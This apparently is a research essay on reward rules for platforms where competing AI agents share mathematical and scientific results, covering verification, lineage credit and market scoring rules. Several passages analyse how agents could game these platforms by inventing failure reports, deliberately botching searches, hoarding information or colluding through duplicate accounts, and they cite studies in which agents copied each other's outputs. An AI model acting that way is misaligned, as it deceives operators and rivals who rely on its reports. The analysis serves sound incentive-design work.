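A verifier tests a solution directly, so it doesn't matter whether other agents agree with it. But much of what agents tell each other is harder to check.

| What a rival reports | How to check it | What may still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A solution and its score | Run the verifier | Whether the verifier tests the right thing |
| A method | Run the code | Whether it works on other problems |
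| A result from noisy data | Repeat the analysis | Whether a different answer means the report was false |
| A failed approach | Repeat the search | Whether a better search would have succeeded |

DeepMind's experiment illustrates the uncertainty in the first row. The flaw was in the grading program built around Lean, not in Lean itself. A formal proof can also be valid without matching the theorem in the accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes such a mismatch in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication. Torres also reports that mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a formally verified proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet understands. A rival can thus share a result that is certainly true but hardly usable by others.

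When no program can check results, people may not be able to review them as fast as agents produce them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work on theoretical research for several weeks and estimate that they would need months to review all the output. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew the three because of errors. That is a tiny share of the total, but a day isn't long enough to find out how many others contain mistakes.

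Biology has the further problem that checking a claim often requires laboratory work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that tests in mathematics and program search cost almost nothing, whereas biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A false lead from a rival could therefore waste months.

Repeating a rival's analysis doesn't always show whether the rival was honest. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that tested the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and still produced a range of estimates, partly because they made different choices in their analyses. Matching reports can also mislead, because they may amount to only one piece of evidence if the agents copied each other. In trial runs where the agents weren't isolated, they found and copied each other's outputs.

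### Why failures are the hardest reports to verify

If an agent reports that a family of constructions doesn't work, it makes a claim about every construction in the family, including those it never tried. The report contains no solution for a verifier to test. A rival can repeat the search, but the report was supposed to save that work. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this problem by proving that no solution exists, though most failed attempts don't lead to such a proof. For example, the kissing number in eleven dimensions has an upper bound of 868, so no one needs to look for an arrangement of 869 spheres.

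A dishonest competitor can mislead rivals by claiming that a promising approach failed. The lie takes almost no effort, and a rival that believes it may abandon the approach without learning that the claim was false.

Such lies also make honest reports less useful. Suppose agent B thinks an approach has a 50% chance of working and that, if it does work, a competent search would find the solution 60% of the time. If B trusts a rival's report of failure, it should lower its estimate to 29%. If B thinks one rival in three would report failure whatever happened, it should lower its estimate only to 38%. An agent that tries any approach with at least a one-in-three chance of working would then repeat the search, even when the report was honest.

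No published experiment seems to have measured how often agents invent failures to mislead rivals. But honest reports can also be wrong. In the 936-agent study, 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Maier also describes agents that plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" in a system's ability to improve itself.

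Agents may also be poor at noticing and remembering failures. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that no tested model suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist. Claims of no effect became much rarer in scientific papers after the release of ChatGPT, although that could have other causes. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) notes that existing research agents struggle to retain what they learn about failed directions over long projects.

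Records that nobody can edit afterwards would help with part of the problem. In *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design, researchers and agents worked in a shared repository that created a record of each run before it started. Each record fixed the code version, the settings and digital fingerprints of the data. The team released all 482 records, including 31 for runs that failed or were stopped.

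With such records, a rival wouldn't have to repeat every run. If a fifth of the runs were invented and a rerun would expose any fake, rerunning ten at random would catch at least one about 89% of the time. *MACC* proposes a reward for reproducing results, which could encourage these checks.

But the records show only what an agent ran, not whether it made a serious attempt. An agent that wanted to discourage rivals from pursuing a good idea could test it with badly chosen settings and record every run accurately. Anyone who repeated those runs would get the same failures.

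## Which reward rules make sharing pay?

Even if every report is honest, a platform still has to decide how much each agent earns when several contribute to one result. Suppose agent A posts a construction that contains a useful idea but scores nothing because it is invalid. Agent B builds on it and reaches 10 points. Agent C then refines B's solution and reaches 11. A sponsor has promised one unit of prize money per point.

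| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Payment for improvement | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Lineage credit of 30% | 3 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Equal shares | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

*Payments for the same history under four rules*

With lineage credit, each agent passes 30% of its gain to the author of the work it directly used. B gives A 3 of its 10 units, and C gives B 0.3 of its 1 unit.

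The sponsor pays 11 in every case, but agents that knew the rule in advance might have acted differently. If the winner takes everything, A has no reason to post, and B should keep its solution secret until the last minute so that C can't overtake it. Payment for improvement removes B's reason for secrecy, because B keeps its 10 units whatever C does, but it still gives A no reason to post.

Suppose that only A has the idea, and that once A posts it, A and B are equally likely to reach 10 points first. Ignoring C's later refinement, A can expect 5 from posting under payment for improvement, and 6.5 with lineage credit, because A also collects 3 if B gets there first. If A keeps the idea and has a probability *q* of reaching 10 points alone, it can expect 10*q*. A should therefore post if *q* is below 50% under payment for improvement, or below 65% with lineage credit. If the credit is a fraction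 *f* of B's gain, the limit is (1 + *f*)/2, so an agent that is almost certain to succeed alone will keep its idea unless it can collect nearly all of B's gain.

### Payment for improvement

This rule grew out of prediction markets, where people bet on an uncertain event and the price serves as a forecast. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, introduced market scoring rules, which reward each trader for improving the forecast. Anyone can replace the published probability with their own. A trader who changes the probability of the outcome that eventually happens from *r* to *r*′ earns

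*b* ln(*r*′/*r*),

where *b* sets the size of the payments.

For example, if *b* = 100 and the market probability of an event is 50%, one trader might raise it to 80% and another might then raise it to 90%. If the event happens, the first earns 47.0 and the second 11.8. The total, 58.8, is what a single trader would have earned by raising the probability from 50% to 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the first loses 91.6 and the second 69.3.

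A trader who trades only once can expect to earn the most by being honest. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely can expect 19.3 from moving the probability to 80%, but only 14.8 from exaggerating to 90%. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or 69.3, however many people trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that getting an estimate from a group therefore costs no more than getting one from an individual.

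Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, applied the same idea to machine-learning contests. Their mechanism publishes the current solution *w*. A participant who wants to change it to *w*′ deposits some money and reveals the change to everyone. At the end, the sponsor measures the error *L* of each version on test data *X* that no participant has seen, and each participant makes a profit of

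*L*(*w*; *X*) − *L*(*w*′; *X*).

If *T* changes lead from the starting solution *w*₀ to the final solution *w*ₜ, the error of every version in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, so the profits add up to

*L*(*w*₀; *X*) − *L*(*w*ₜ; *X*).

The sponsor pays only for the total improvement. If the error in the three-agent example starts at 20, B earns 10 for lowering it to 10, and C then earns 1 for lowering it to 9.

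The cancellation also makes the rule hard to cheat with duplicate accounts. An owner gains nothing by splitting one improvement into several submissions or spreading it across accounts. The owner also gains nothing by having one account spoil the solution so that another can repair it, because the first account loses as much as the second gains.

Abernethy and Frongillo offer their mechanism as an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which they say give leading teams a strong reason to keep their techniques private. They also object that a team just short of the 10% target earned nothing, and that a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one. The smaller annual prizes did, however, give teams some reward for partial progress. Their mechanism requires competitors to work on a common solution whether or not they want to help each other.

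The mechanism pays for solutions, though, not methods. Abernethy and Frongillo consider this an advantage because companies with proprietary software can take part. But it doesn't help a platform that wants agents to explain how they found their solutions. If A replaced a working solution with its invalid construction, A would also have to pay for the damage, even if B later made good use of the idea, so A would need to post the construction somewhere else.

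The deposit covers such losses and discourages agents from submitting changes that only fit the public data, since they lose money if the hidden test shows no improvement. But it may keep cautious participants away. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes experimental markets with ten agents running on GPT-5.2. In pilot runs, agents instructed to avoid risk rarely traded and put most or all of their money elsewhere, so they were left out of the experiment.

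Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving the first participants vouchers instead of requiring them to bet their own money. That would make duplicate accounts worthwhile again, because one participant could collect several vouchers and use them to place opposite bets from different accounts, profiting from the winning bet while losing only the voucher on the other.

EinsteinArena wouldn't need deposits, because its verifier is public and agents know the size of an improvement before they submit it. The difficulty would be choosing what to measure. Suppose a sponsor had offered $1 million for reducing the total overlap in the 594-sphere problem from 0.156 to zero, paid in proportion to the reduction. The agent alpha_omega_agents would have earned about $924,000 for bringing it down to 0.0119. KawaiiCorgi, which started from an overlap of about 10⁻¹⁰ and produced the first valid arrangement, would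 have earned less than a tenth of a cent. Paying in proportion to progress rewards near misses, but it can leave almost nothing for the step that completes the result. The sponsor could reserve part of the money for a valid solution, but would have to decide how much.

### When waiting pays more than revealing

Hanson's rule makes honesty the best choice for someone who trades once, but someone who can trade again may do better by waiting. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that whether waiting is better depends on whether the traders' pieces of information are substitutes, meaning each is worth less once you have the other, or complements, meaning each is worth more.

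Suppose two agents have each tested the same construction, which has an even chance of working, and each test is right 80% of the time. Their results are substitutes. Now suppose the construction works only if both of its halves do, each half has an even chance of working, and each agent knows about a different half. Their knowledge is complementary, because knowing that one half works is of little use until you know about the other.

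| | Reveals first | Reveals second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of one construction | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two halves that must both work | 0.31 | 0.50 |

*Expected payment under Hanson's rule if both agents are honest, with b = 1 and logarithms to base 2*

Each agent wants to reveal its result first when there are two tests, but second when there are two halves. If agent A can act both before and after agent B, A should say nothing until B has revealed what it knows.

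Chen and colleagues prove that for one kind of substitute information, the only equilibrium is for traders to reveal everything immediately. In their example, customers who each know whether their own product broke bet on whether the manufacturer used poor materials. Independent pieces of information, such as votes that jointly decide an election, are complements, and revealing them immediately is no longer an equilibrium. Traders may wait, or they may bluff by betting against their own information and later profiting from correcting the error. If such a market has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades.

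*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines substitutes and complements more generally, so its results apply beyond these two cases. Under its strict definitions, everyone reveals substitutes as early as possible and complements as late as possible. Similar results hold for some contests, including Abernethy and Frongillo's. Chen and Waggoner also looked for a way to turn any given set of information into substitutes by choosing the payment rule, and found that in general there isn't one.

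Partial results are often complements. In the kissing number contest, alpha_omega_agents had a good geometry and KawaiiCorgi had a way of making a nearly valid arrangement exact. Neither would have produced a record alone. If only a valid arrangement had earned money, each would have had a reason to wait for the other. Two reports that the same approach failed are closer to substitutes, since the second adds less than the first. Agents might therefore share information about dead ends quickly if a rule paid them for it.

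Chen and colleagues suggest reducing the payment for later trades. In the example with two halves, suppose a trade made after B's turn earns only a fraction δ of the usual payment. A can then expect 0.31 if it reveals its half at once and 0.50δ if it waits, so it does better to reveal at once if δ is below about 0.62. Discounting doesn't guarantee immediate honesty in general, but they prove that the market's remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. But an agent working on a slow research direction has nothing to reveal until late, so the discount would cut its reward too.

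Another way to stop people waiting is to close the contest as soon as someone's answer is good enough. In *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums*, Jain, Chen and Parkes (2014) study a forum where the asker does this but nobody knows how demanding the asker is. Suppose two users each know half of the answer. Either half alone would satisfy the asker a third of the time, and both halves together always would.

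Suppose two users each hold half of an answer, and one half alone satisfies the asker a third of the time. If the best answer wins the whole prize and both users reply immediately, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. A user who waits for the other to reply has a 2/3 chance, because whenever the first half fails to satisfy the asker, the second user can combine both halves and win. So both should wait. If the asker instead divides the prize according to how much value each user added, a user who waits gets two-thirds of the prize two-thirds of the time, or 44% of it on average. That is less than the 50% expected from replying immediately, so neither should wait. This remains true as long as half an answer satisfies the asker at least 29% of the time.

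Jain and colleagues find that payment for added value brings immediate answers in many but not all cases with complements. They prove that no rule that meets three conditions they consider reasonable can make immediate sharing the only equilibrium in every case. An operator therefore needs some idea of how agents' findings fit together before choosing a rule.

### Do AI agents trade as the theory predicts?

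Galanis (2026) tested Hanson's rule on AI agents in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. In each market, three agents received private information about a yes-or-no question and together knew enough to be certain of the answer. Galanis chose questions for which rational traders would move the price to the correct value in every equilibrium, so a wrong price points to a fault in the agents' reasoning rather than in the rule.

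Across 1,772 markets, the median price of the correct answer was 0.91, where 1 means certainty. The median was almost 1 for the two easier types of question and 0.73 for the third type. For the hardest type, in which agents had to reason through several layers of what the others knew, it was 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The average was much worse than the median because agents were confidently wrong in a few markets.

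Galanis ran 576 more markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier types, but on the hardest type they mostly replaced confident mistakes with prices close to 0.5. Models released since then may do better.

In some of the markets, agents could also post public messages, but this made no clear difference to accuracy. Galanis reports that in 99% of markets, agents on average hoarded information. That figure compares the length of their public messages with that of their private notes, but a short message can still contain the most important fact. An AI judge more directly estimated how much each message revealed about the sender's private information. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds, as though they thought the market might end each time. They didn't reveal more on their own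 last trade, when honesty could no longer hurt them. Telling them to plan ahead had no effect either.

These agents held information back, but not in the calculated way the theory describes. If they were partly acting out of habit, they might still wait after an operator removed the reward for waiting. The experiment also gave agents their information. It can't show whether a market would encourage them to look for new findings or explain their methods.

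Even a rule that makes every agent reveal what it knows is of limited use if they all know the same things. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran markets under Hanson's rule with ten agents, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The agents tended to be right or wrong together. If their errors had been independent and each agent had been wrong 44% of the time, all ten would have been wrong on only about one question in 3,700.

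A standard formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of a group. If the errors of *N* forecasters have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. A sponsor might get more from one agent running on a different model than from several more copies of the same one.

### Lineage credit

Lineage credit rewards the idea that goes unpaid under payment for improvement. In the three-agent example, this reward is deducted from the earnings of whoever built on the idea, so C earns 0.7 instead of 1 for the same refinement. If the refinement requires computing time worth 0.8, C won't make it.

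B can also save 3 units by not mentioning A. If sources are paid from a separate fund, as at TopCoder, B saves nothing by leaving A out, but B's owner could gain 3 units by naming a second account instead of A. An operator could combine a small deduction from the winner with a larger payment from the fund, but there would still be some reason to cheat in both ways.

Giving credit only for work that an agent used directly also lets agents get credit for reposting others' work. Suppose agent D downloads A's construction, tidies it up and reposts it before B begins. If B builds on D's version, D gets the 3 units. A gets nothing, because D's version is still invalid and gained no points. If D had to pass on 30% of the credit it received, A would get 0.9 units, still much less than it deserves.

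Agents could also post hundreds of vague suggestions and claim a share of any later solution that resembles one of them. To judge these claims, the operator would need to know who posted what and when. EinsteinArena has part of this record because, according to Bianchi and colleagues, its database keeps all of an agent's earlier personal bests. Time stamps can show that one agent posted before another, but not whether the other read the post.

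### Rewards for reproducing a result

*MACC* proposes rewarding both agents when one reproduces the other's result. This encourages agents to check each other's work, and it gives the original author a reason to describe its model and settings clearly enough for a rival to repeat the experiment. *MACC*'s shared board records whether each entry is a new result or a reproduction, and what reward it earned. The paper also suggests using these records to train a neural network that adjusts the rewards over time.

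Such rewards would be most useful for results that depend partly on luck. EinsteinArena's verifier already checks every solution, so a second agent would add little by submitting the same coordinates.

The proposal lists two ways to cheat. Agents could submit fabricated results in bulk, or an author and a reproducer could collude. If the author and reproducer each earned 1 unit, an owner with two accounts could post a trivial result from one, reproduce it with the other and collect 2 units for a few seconds' work. The platform could make this harder by choosing reproducers at random. If an owner had 5 of the 100 accounts and posted a result from one, the platform would pick another of that owner's accounts only about 4% of the time. The platform could also reward only results that other agents want to use, but somebody would have to decide which ones those are.

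Suppose the platform extended the idea to failed searches, paying 1 unit for each report and checking 10% of them thoroughly enough to expose any fake. An agent that invents a report keeps the payment 90% of the time. Inventing reports would be unprofitable on average only if the agent lost at least 9 units whenever a check exposed it. A platform with anonymous accounts can't collect such a penalty unless agents deposit the money in advance, and a deposit nine times the reward would probably discourage honest agents too.

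### Group rewards

Equal shares would give A 3.67 units without anyone having to work out whose idea B used, so nobody would gain by hiding a source. Everyone would also gain when a teammate's score rose.

The weakness of equal shares is that each agent receives only part of what its own work is worth. Suppose C's refinement takes 0.5 units of computing time. Under payment for improvement, C earns 1 unit, which is a net gain. With equal shares, C receives only a third of that unit, which is a net loss, even though the group as a whole would gain from the work. The problem gets worse as the group grows, because each agent's share of the value it adds gets smaller.

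A mixture of the two rules can keep both agents interested. If the sponsor paid half the money for improvements and divided the other half equally, C would receive 0.67 for its refinement, enough to cover the computing time. A would still get 1.83 for its idea.

Duplicate accounts are a much bigger problem here than under payment for improvement. In a group of three, an owner who secretly added one more account would raise its share from a third to a half without doing any work. Group rewards therefore suit a closed team better than a platform that anyone can join. A platform could limit payments to agents that contributed something, but an owner could easily have each account contribute something trivial.

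### Delayed disclosure and minimum margins

A platform can also change what agents gain from sharing by choosing when solutions become public. In the contests between people, delaying publication kept approaches more varied, but a delay also means agents may repeat work a rival has already finished. Accounts with the same owner can get around the delay by sharing privately, which gives them an advantage over rivals that have to wait.

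The operator must also decide whether an agent gets credit from the day it submits a solution or the day the solution becomes public. Credit from the submission date protects the agent from a rival that reaches the same result before publication. However, in the models where each stage earns credit, agents publish promptly because they fear such a rival. An agent that could secure its claim with a sealed submission would have no reason to reveal its solution and could continue working with a head start. The platform would therefore have to open sealed submissions automatically after a fixed time.

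Minimum improvement margins stop agents from taking first place with a trivial change, but they can also give agents a reason to withhold improvements. Suppose the margin is 1 point, and agents D and E each find a different improvement worth 0.6 points. Neither improvement is enough to take first place alone, but the two together would add 1.2 points, which is enough. Each agent therefore keeps its improvement secret while it looks for another 0.4 points.

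A margin is less necessary when agents are paid for improvement, since a trivial change earns little. A small one may still be worthwhile if checking submissions takes a lot of resources or scores depend on luck. The larger the margin, the more an agent can gain by saving up small improvements. EinsteinArena's margin applies only to first place, which should limit this harm.

### Separate funds for slow directions

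Slow directions do better when agents are rewarded for improvement rather than for time in the lead. In the ten-period example, tweaks add 1 point per period and a slow direction has a 60% chance of succeeding after six periods. Suppose success produces a 15-point solution and every solution is public. By then the rival's tweaks have reached 6 points, so a success improves the best score by 9. The slow direction is worth 5.4 points on average. If both agents had spent those six periods looking for the same tweaks, they would have earned about 3 points each.

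But the agent on the slow direction earns nothing for six periods, and every tweak by a rival lowers its eventual reward. With enough rivals, tweaks might reach 15 points before it finishes, and it would earn nothing even if it succeeded. Its owner also has to pay for the computing time. If that costs 4 units, the slow direction is still worth trying on average, but an owner with only 2 units can't afford to start.

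A separate fund could pay for this work in advance, or at least guarantee a reward that doesn't shrink as rivals improve the leading solution. That money isn't available for immediate improvements, and somebody has to choose which directions to support before there are scores to compare. Owners could present ordinary tweaks as new directions, or take the money, do very little and report a failure. Manso's model suggests keeping most of the reward for later success, but an owner that can't afford the early work needs some money upfront.

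One compromise is to reward intermediate steps. Banerjee and colleagues recommend breaking a large project into many small tasks, each with its own credit. This works only if someone can describe the tasks in advance. The operators of EinsteinArena could hardly have offered a prize for the 496 vectors that the best constructions turned out to share, because nobody knew about them beforehand. A fund for research directions that are slow to produce results would sometimes have to pay for work long before it could check the work's value.

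### Which rules have AI agents faced?

The rules differ greatly in how much evidence there is behind them.

| Rule | Evidence from | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for sending information | AI agents | Eight models, with and without the bonus |
| Market scoring rule | AI agents | How well prices combine private information |
| Group reward | AI agents | One run, in which the operator announced it partway through |
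| Minimum margin | AI agents | EinsteinArena uses one, with no comparison group |
| Separate track | People using agents | Parameter Golf had one, with no comparison group |
| Lineage credit | People | TopCoder, together with open code and a smaller first prize |
| Delayed disclosure | People | The TopCoder and MATLAB contests |
| Collaborative mechanism | Theory | Proofs about what participants should do |
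| Reward for author and reproducer | Theory | The design of a platform |

Only the test of the 10% sharing bonus changed a reward for AI agents and measured the effect on their cooperation. Those agents had instructions to help each other, so the result may not apply to competing agents.

The bonus would also be easy to abuse on an open platform. In the experiment, software could tell whether an agent had sent a true piece of information, but a discussion board has no such check, so an agent paid for each post could write thousands. Bianchi and colleagues warn that even honest lists of failed attempts are just noise if nobody explains them. An operator could pay only for posts that helped another agent improve its solution, but it would then have to trace which agents used which posts, as it would for lineage credit.
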